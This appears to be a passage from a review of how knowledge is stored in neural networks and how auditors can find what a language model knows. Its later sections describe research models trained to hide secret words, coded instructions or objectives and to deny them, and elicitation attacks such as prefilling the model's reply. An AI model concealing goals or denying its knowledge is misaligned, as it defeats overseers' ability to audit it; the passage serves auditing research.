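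These experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether an engineer could read or delete one fact. Feldman and colleagues say such memories can't be directly inspected or edited. Each entry's value is an unlabeled vector, an answer can combine several entries, and one entry can contribute to many answers. The remaining feed-forward layers can also store facts.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes *Engram*, a design by researchers at Peking University and the AI company DeepSeek that makes the address easier to predict. The latest two or three tokens determine which table rows the model reads. A *hash function*, a fixed formula, turns each sequence of tokens into a row number. Engram uses eight such functions for each sequence length, each with its own table, and joins the resulting rows into one vector.

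The network then computes a *gate* between 0 and 1 from the match between that vector and its current activations, and multiplies the vector by this number before adding it to the residual stream. For example, if the text is about a crossword whose answer is "Eiffel Tower", the gate could reduce the influence of content about Paris. This lets the network handle conflicts between the table and the context, but not between the table and the network's other weights.

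An inspector can calculate which rows "Eiffel Tower" uses without running the model, but other sequences use those rows too. If each table has a million rows and the training text contains 100 million different sequences, each row serves about 100 of them. Two sequences are very unlikely to share all eight rows, so the combination identifies "Eiffel Tower". Erasing those rows, however, would damage nearly 800 other sequences, most of which would lose one row each. This representation is distributed by Hinton and colleagues' definition, although its location is predictable.

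The address also depends on wording. Gershman and colleagues explain that when a memory assigns addresses at random, similar keys don't systematically lead to similar contents. Engram's hash functions have much the same effect. "Eiffel Tower" and "Tour Eiffel" get unrelated rows, so an engineer would have to change both rows.

Cheng and colleagues compared a model with 27 billion weights, 5.7 billion of them in Engram tables, to a mixture-of-experts model of the same size. The Engram model scored higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge (60.4 versus 57.4), and on TriviaQA (50.7 versus 48.8). The gain was larger on BBH, a test of reasoning (55.9 versus 50.9). In a separate test, keeping a table of 100 billion weights in ordinary computer memory, outside the graphics processor, slowed the model by at most 2.8%.

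When the researchers switched off Engram's tables in a trained model, it kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 81% to 93% of its reading comprehension scores. They conclude that Engram is the main store of the model's factual knowledge, but caution that the model had never run without the tables during training.

The result could also mean that the tables mainly tell later layers which person or thing the text names, so switching them off prevents the model from recalling facts that those later layers store. Cheng and colleagues found that Engram's early layers don't have to assemble a name such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" from its parts. The activations in its fifth layer were most similar to those in about the twelfth layer of the comparison model. To separate the two explanations, an inspector could erase the rows for "Eiffel Tower" and ask where Gustave Eiffel's most famous building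 is. A correct answer would suggest that the location is stored outside those rows.

### Training chosen knowledge into removable weights

*Gradient routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) controls which weights each piece of training data can change, without adding a knowledge store to the network. The network uses all its weights to make a prediction, but when training corrects the error, a mask blocks the correction from reaching some of them.

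Suppose a network's output for the Eiffel Tower is the sum of a main weight and a removable weight, both starting at 0, and the correct output is 1. Ordinary training changes both weights equally, to 0.5, so deleting the removable weight leaves half the answer. If training instead updates only the removable weight for this example, that weight becomes 1 and the main weight stays at 0, so deleting the removable weight removes the whole answer.

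The same example shows how routing can work even if engineers leave some of the relevant text unlabeled. Once the removable weight is 1, an unlabeled sentence about the tower causes no error, so the main weight does not change. Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption*. Absorption depends on the order of training, though. If the unlabeled sentence comes first, both weights rise to 0.5, and the output is already correct when the labeled sentence arrives.

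They tested the method on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove stories that mentioned forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the data, and routed selected words from them to extra neurons that they later deleted. When they had labeled only some of these stories, routing removed more than retraining from scratch without the labeled ones. It also made the model worse at other stories, and more so as they routed more text. When they had labeled all of these stories, leaving them out of training was the most robust method.

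Cloud and colleagues also tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million weights. They routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons made the model much worse at predicting all kinds of text, so they repaired it by training it briefly on ordinary text. They then retrained it on two virology texts to see how much of its virology knowledge would return.

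After this, the model's loss was higher than before the deletion, by 0.182 on virology and 0.032 on ordinary text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token, so these increases mean that probability fell by about 17% and 3%. The deletion affected virology more than ordinary text, even when the researchers left the 20 routed words out of the calculation. A reduction of only 17% suggests that much of what the model used to predict virology text was still in the other weights, or came back quickly.

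Absorption can also localize more knowledge than an engineer wants. When Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to one entry of the residual stream, the words most closely aligned with that entry also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Florida". Deleting a model's knowledge of one state might therefore damage its knowledge of others.

Later work has tried to make the method more reliable. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents a variant called Selective Gradient Masking and reports that unlabeled examples of the target knowledge mostly update the removable weights, as absorption predicts. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several removable modules in one model, so a developer could offer different capabilities to different users. The paper tests models of up to 5 billion weights, including one with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity,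 nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

All these methods require engineers to choose, before training, which knowledge will be removable. That is practical for a subject like virology, but less so for single facts, since nobody knows in advance which will turn out to be wrong or private.

### Networks with few connections

Engineers can also make a network store knowledge more locally without choosing where each piece goes. In a *weight-sparse transformer*, training forces most weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compared such models with ordinary ones that predicted text about equally well. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could while it still did the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in the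 sparse models. Deleting only those circuits severely impaired performance, which suggests that the rest of the network could not adequately replace them.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model. A weight with a clear role in one kind of text can still do something else in another, so an engineer who deletes it may not foresee every effect.

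A network whose weights must be mostly zero is less capable than an ordinary network of the same size, and *Individual Parameters* describes these sparse models as retaining only "some language modeling capability". Comparing sparse and ordinary models that predict text equally well doesn't measure this loss, because it ignores how much larger the sparse model must be to match the ordinary one. Since an ordinary model can be more capable, OpenAI's researchers also trained *bridges*, which translate between its activations and those of a sparse model. These could help an inspector study an existing model without replacing it. But the small circuits perform simple tasks, and researchers have not yet shown that the location of one building would have its own circuit.

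### Concepts that carry extra information

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the *concept bottleneck model* in 2020. It makes a network's activations local at one chosen layer. The first part of the network takes an input, such as a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, and scores each concept on a list written by people, which might include "iron" and "tower". The second part computes an answer from those scores alone. An inspector can read the scores, correct a wrong one and see how the answer changes.

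Even with a bottleneck, knowledge of what iron looks like can be spread across the weights of all the layers before it. If an engineer sets the score for "iron" to zero, the part of the network after the bottleneck can no longer use that score, but the part before the bottleneck can still recognize iron.

The scores may also carry information that the concept names don't describe, a problem called *leakage*. Suppose the network scores "iron" at 0.9 for the Eiffel Tower and 0.8 for Blackpool Tower in England, and the second part has learned to answer "Paris" for the higher score and "Blackpool" for the lower. An inspector who treats any score above 0.5 as a yes sees the same concepts in both cases and can't explain the different answers. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before the second part uses them would prevent this, but the model would then give the same answer for both towers unless someone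 added another concept to distinguish them.

An inspector can test for leakage by training a new network to recover information that the scores shouldn't contain. Cloud and colleagues tested a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers this way. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from the second half alone. The decoder reproduced 5 to 9 but gave nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4, so the second half contained little information about them. Without routing, even a network trained on only five digits produced codes from which a decoder could reconstruct the other five well, so what a code was trained for is a poor guide to what it contains.

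### Which of these designs are glocal?

A network with a readable store may look glocal, with the store as the key and the network's activity as the map, but it meets Goertzel's definition only if the same item has both records and each tends to evoke the other. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the designs with a store compare as follows:

| Design | Does the network's activity call up the entry? | Does the entry affect the network's activity? | Is the fact also in the weights? |
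|---|---|---|---|
| RAG with a separate search program | No, the question does | Yes, through the prompt | Usually, if the fact is well known |
| Nearest-neighbor model | Yes | Only after the chosen word joins the text | Usually, if the fact is well known |
| Limited-memory model | Yes | Yes, through the inserted text | Only if training failed to keep it out |
| Memory layer | Yes | Yes | Possibly, in the other layers |
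| Engram | No, the latest tokens do | Yes, if the gate allows | Possibly, in the other layers |

Memory layers have links in both directions, but Berges and colleagues didn't test whether an entry holds one item and little else, as a local record must. Engram's rows don't qualify as local records, because they serve many sequences and the network can't retrieve a row by activating its pattern for the tower.

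Co-LMLM comes closest. Its activity while it processes the tower's name helps to form the query, and the returned text changes its later activity. If "Paris" is also in the weights because the marking missed some mentions, the fact is stored both there and in its entry. The design would then be glocal for exactly those facts that it failed to keep out of the network, and an engineer who deleted their entries would leave the records in the weights.

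## What an outside auditor can find out

An outside auditor could search Co-LMLM's store for every entry whose value is "Paris" and trace each one to its source document. The search would show what the store contains, but not what the network learned in its weights. An ordinary language model has no such store, so an auditor has to question it, examine its internals or study how its developer trained it.

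One convincing demonstration is enough to show that a model knows where the Eiffel Tower is. A claim that the model has no knowledge of some kind, such as the home addresses of private individuals, is much harder to support.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With *black-box* access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and see its outputs. With *white-box* access, the auditor can also read the weights and activations and retrain the model. *Grey-box* access falls between the two and might include the probability of each possible next word. *Outside-the-box* access covers the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results.

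| What the auditor can use | To show that a fact is present | To support a claim that a kind of fact is absent |
|---|---|---|
| A readable knowledge base | Find the entry | Search every entry, then check what the rules could derive |
| Questions and answers | Get the fact from a question that doesn't give it away | Estimate how rarely a certain kind of question brings out such facts |
| Weights and activations | Also test candidate answers with a probe | Also look for features, and retrain the model to see what returns |
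| Training data and records | Show that the model could have learned it | Search the data for text that states or implies such facts |

An auditor can do a complete search for stated facts only in the knowledge base, and still has to confirm that the copy being inspected is the one in use.

Training data can mislead an auditor, because a model may fail to learn facts that the data states and may learn facts that it never states. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", using conversations that never contained the word. The model learned the word from the hints, but an auditor who searched the conversations for it would have found nothing.

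### What 3,000 failed questions establish

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't state the home addresses of private individuals. An auditor draws 3,000 names at random from a population register, asks for each person's address and never gets a correct answer. If the model would give the right address for a proportion *r* of the people on the register, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row is

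*(1 − r)^3000*

When *r* is 0.1%, this chance is about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, *n* failures and no successes give an upper limit of about 3/*n*, so the auditor would need about three million questions to lower the limit to one in a million. If the register lists 10 million people, a limit of 0.1% still allows for up to 10,000 correct addresses.

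The limit applies only to questions that the auditor draws and words in the same way. It doesn't cover people missing from the register or questions in another language. It also applies only to what the model answers, and the model may have stored more. If the model gives a stored address only half the time when asked, the limit on stored addresses is 0.2%. If the developer has trained it to refuse all such questions, the test sets no limit on what its weights contain.

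Random questions are also a poor way to look for one particular fact. If an auditor asks 3,000 questions about landmarks drawn at random from a list of 50,000, the chance that any of them concerns the Eiffel Tower is only about 6%. Choosing each question based on earlier answers usually works better. But if that search fails, the auditor can't calculate a limit from it, because the questions aren't a random sample.

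Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave on other inputs unless the auditor makes further assumptions. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying problem.

### Turning a model's answers into a list

Auditing a model would be easier if auditors could convert its knowledge into something like a knowledge base. Early tests started from facts that researchers already had. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned triples and question-answer pairs into statements with a missing word, and checked how highly a model ranked the right word among all words in a fixed vocabulary. Their test, LAMA, has about 50,000 facts. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) explains that a LAMA score is only a lower bound, because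 a model that fails on one wording of a fact may succeed on another. LAMA also can't reveal knowledge that researchers didn't think to test for.

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, avoided this restriction by taking each new question from earlier answers. They started by asking GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for triples about Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who anticipated hyperlinks. They used the same model to pick out the names in its answers, then asked for triples about each name. This led to MIT in one step and Kyoto in three. They stopped at the tenth level, after 27 hours and $3,500, and merged duplicate relations such as "isA" and "instanceOf". The result is GPTKB, a knowledge base that anyone can search.

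Two later versions followed, from Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, and Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB 2.0*:

| Version | Source model | Triples | Entities | Triples judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB (2024) | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | 31% |
| GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | 75% |
| GPTKB 2.0 (2026) | Not stated | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | 94.5% |

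The percentages in the last column are not directly comparable. For the first two versions, another language model judged a sample of triples against web search results. The 31% for 2024 includes only the triples it could confirm, and it classed a further 61% as plausible. For GPTKB 2.0, people checked 200 triples, which leaves a margin of error of about three percentage points. The percentages also depend on the source model. When Hu and colleagues collected triples about similar numbers of entities from three models in 2024, they could confirm 38% for GPT-4o-mini, 69% for Llama 3.1 70B and 78% for GPT-4o.

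An auditor can use such a list to answer questions that the model answers badly. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) counted about 1.2 million people in GPTKB v1.5. When ChatGPT was asked how many individuals it knew, it replied that it didn't "know" any. The paper also found that events recorded in GPTKB became much rarer around June 2024, which OpenAI gives as the end of GPT-4.1's training data.

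### What the list misses

Ghosh and colleagues searched the list for sensitive information and found almost no contact details. They concluded that GPT-4.1's knowledge was well filtered, but the list only weakly supports that conclusion. The model may have left out private details because the prompts asked for general knowledge, or because its training discouraged it from giving them. Ghosh and colleagues warn that their analysis offers no formal guarantee of privacy, and they distinguish it from research that tries to extract private data by attacking a model.

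The list also omits facts that follow logically from ones it contains. If one person is another's spouse, the reverse must also hold, but only about 8,000 of the 318,000 spouse triples in the first version had a counterpart. In GPTKB v1.5, the share was 16%. To check whether the method had missed the others, Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing counterparts. It gave the right name in 9 cases, no name in 13 and a wrong name in the rest. Most of these gaps therefore seem to come from the model, which fits the evidence that language models often recall a fact in only one direction.

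Repeating an extraction on the same model can produce a different list. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) ran the method ten times on GPT-4.1-mini with the same settings and ancient Babylon as the topic. Each run produced about 1,700 named entities. On average, two runs shared a third of their combined names, so about half the names in one list were missing from the other. Some of these were different wordings of the same name, and when the researchers also counted close matches in meaning, 58% of the names had a match. Names absent from Wikidata, a large public knowledge base, recurred least often. An auditor looking for obscure facts should therefore combine several runs, which the researchers found makes the results more stable.

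With Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1, extraction on the same topic was still producing new entities after 96 hours, most of them invented or irrelevant. A longer list is therefore not necessarily more complete, and an auditor who wants to measure a model's knowledge has to remove the invented entities first.

The extraction process adds errors of its own. Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 triples they could not verify. In 32, the relation led to the wrong object. Nine had an ambiguous, obscure or nonexistent subject, and nine had a dubious relation, probably because the method had merged two relations that only looked alike. An auditor who finds a false triple therefore can't assume the model would make the same claim if asked.

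GPTKB 2.0 makes some of these errors easier to trace. It gives each entity an identifier and a description, so that Munich the city and *Munich* the film have separate entries. For every fact, users can see the chain of questions that led to it and the other entities that the model considered as matches. Hu and colleagues checked cases in which the method had treated two names as referring to the same thing and found that 9% were wrong. The record of questions and possible matches shows how a triple entered the list, but unlike the supports of a deduction in Cyc, it doesn't explain why the model gave that answer.

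### Facts that a model encodes but doesn't state

Repeated questioning can only find facts that a model states in its answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how much such questioning misses in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They asked roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. If the right answer wasn't among them, they added it to the candidate answers.

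They then measured how well the model could rank the candidates. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" were correct, and four other candidates, including "BMW", were wrong, giving eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B was more likely to produce the right answer than the wrong one in only three of the eight pairs. A linear probe on the model's activations, trained on other questions, scored the right answer higher in all eight.

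On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best measure based on the model's output probabilities. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. That share fell to 7.2% when the model also had to give the correct answer a probability below 1%.

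Asking the model to judge an answer recovers part of this hidden knowledge. In every comparison, the model's probability of calling an answer "true" ranked the candidate answers better than its probability of producing them. An auditor can use this method with grey-box access, without reading any activations.

Both methods need the right answer to be on the list, so an auditor can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to discover a fact nobody has thought of. The experiment also tested whether the models could recognize each fact, not whether they could use it to answer related questions. The models were small, and Gekhman and colleagues left larger ones out because each question required so much computation.

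### Audits with a planted answer

To test an audit, researchers need to know what it should find, so they train a model to have a secret and see whether an auditor can discover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to investigate without telling them what the objective was. The three teams with the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This suggests that more access helps, but only one team had limited access, and the training data may have helped the others more than the weights did.

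Cywiński and colleagues compared individual tools on three kinds of secret. One set of models gave hints about a secret word, and another followed instructions hidden in a simple code. The third gave advice that assumed the user was a woman or, in other versions, a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It was given the kind of secret to look for and guessed the secret from each tool's output.

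The most effective tools needed no access to the model's internals. In a *prefill attack*, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. A variant makes the model write the user's next message, where its training to keep the secret may not apply. These methods uncovered the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. They did much worse on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed it in English, but asking for it in another language helped. A developer can prevent prefill attacks by offering only an ordinary chat window, which doesn't let the auditor write part of the reply.

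Tools that read activations also helped, but less. When the researchers asked directly for the secret, the model could refuse without using it, so the secret was often missing from the activations. The tools worked better while the model was giving hints or advice that depended on the secret. Lists of words close to the activations helped the auditor more than descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, probably because each secret was a specific word or instruction and the descriptions were broad.

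*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) later covered a wider range of secrets. It released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as opposing AI regulation or favoring a particular country. An automated investigator tried to uncover the behaviors with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model being investigated. This result again favors questioning a model over reading its activations.

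In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. They tested these oracles on four auditing tasks without first training them on activations from models with planted secrets. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that such oracles can give vague or invented answers and are hard to evaluate. Suppose a user mentions being a mother, and the oracle correctly reports that the model represents the user as a woman. The oracle may only have reconstructed the word "mother" from the activations, and the auditor could have read that word in the conversation.

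### Do planted secrets resemble natural knowledge?

A method that finds a planted secret may not find something that a model learned in its main training. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their sets of models on little except the secrets. The activations then pointed toward the secret so consistently that the tools for reading them seemed much better than they were. When they revised the experiment, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, which reduced this effect.

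They suspect that secrets which arise during a long and varied training process would be more distributed and harder to find. AuditBench offers some support that training affects how hard secrets are to find. Its hidden behaviors were easier to detect when models had learned them from documents written for the purpose than from examples of the behavior, and harder to detect after more effective training not to confess. An auditor therefore can't use a detection rate from one of these experiments to predict how likely the same tool is to find an unplanned secret in a commercial model.

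*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes a more realistic test, using models whose developers trained them to avoid sensitive topics. These models probably learned the facts about those topics through ordinary training, and the researchers didn't design the concealment. The researchers can still grade the answers because they know the facts that the models avoid.

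Even with realistic secrets, the experiments by Cywiński and colleagues tested only part of an auditor's job, because the auditor always knew that there was a secret. The results don't show how often it would report a secret in a model that had none, or how confident it should be that a model has no secret after failing to find one.

### How much access should auditors have?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input will push a model toward a forbidden answer, instead of trying one prompt after another. The auditor can also test the model without the filters around it. If a filter blocks every reply that contains a home address, a black-box test gives the same result whether or not the model has learned the addresses. Retraining the model can also expose knowledge that the developer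 has suppressed, as it does in tests of deletion.

They also argue that a model's internals can help show that something is absent. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. If a classifier couldn't tell from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, this would be better evidence that the model doesn't than a collection of unbiased answers. But the strength of that evidence depends on the classifier. In the Othello network, a probe for black and white pieces could fail even though the network represented the same information in another form.

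The audits with planted secrets weaken part of this case, since the best tools in two of them worked by asking the model questions. But those audits don't address the argument about filters, and their secrets may have been unusually easy to draw out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because black-box tests examine how the system behaves, work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than stronger access. It leaves open when an auditor should have more access.

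The main risk of giving auditors more access is a leak. Someone who copied the weights could use the model without the developer's safeguards, and competitors could benefit from details of its training. Casper and colleagues think that developers can reduce this risk without excluding auditors. A developer could let auditors run their own analyses on its servers without downloading the weights, although an auditor might be able to reconstruct the weights from some of the results. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Contracts and professional rules could set penalties for disclosure, as they do in financial auditing.

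Money and time limit auditors at every level of access. GPTKB v1.5 cost $14,000 to build, and in 2024 Hu and colleagues estimated that a full extraction from GPT-4o would cost about $825,000. White-box work needs specialists, and preparing to retrain a large model can take weeks or months unless the developer shares its code and settings. Outside-the-box access, which includes such materials, can therefore save time and money on the other kinds of access.

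Casper and colleagues recommend much more access than outside auditors have usually had. In January 2024, they knew of no voluntary external audit of a leading private model that had gone beyond black-box access and limited documentation. In October 2025, Cywiński and colleagues wrote that external auditors still generally had only black-box access to models before release. Casper and colleagues want every audit to disclose its access and methods. An auditor who reports that a model knows no home addresses would have to say whether the claim is based on 3,000 questions the model failed to answer, a search of the training data or an attempt to retrain the model.
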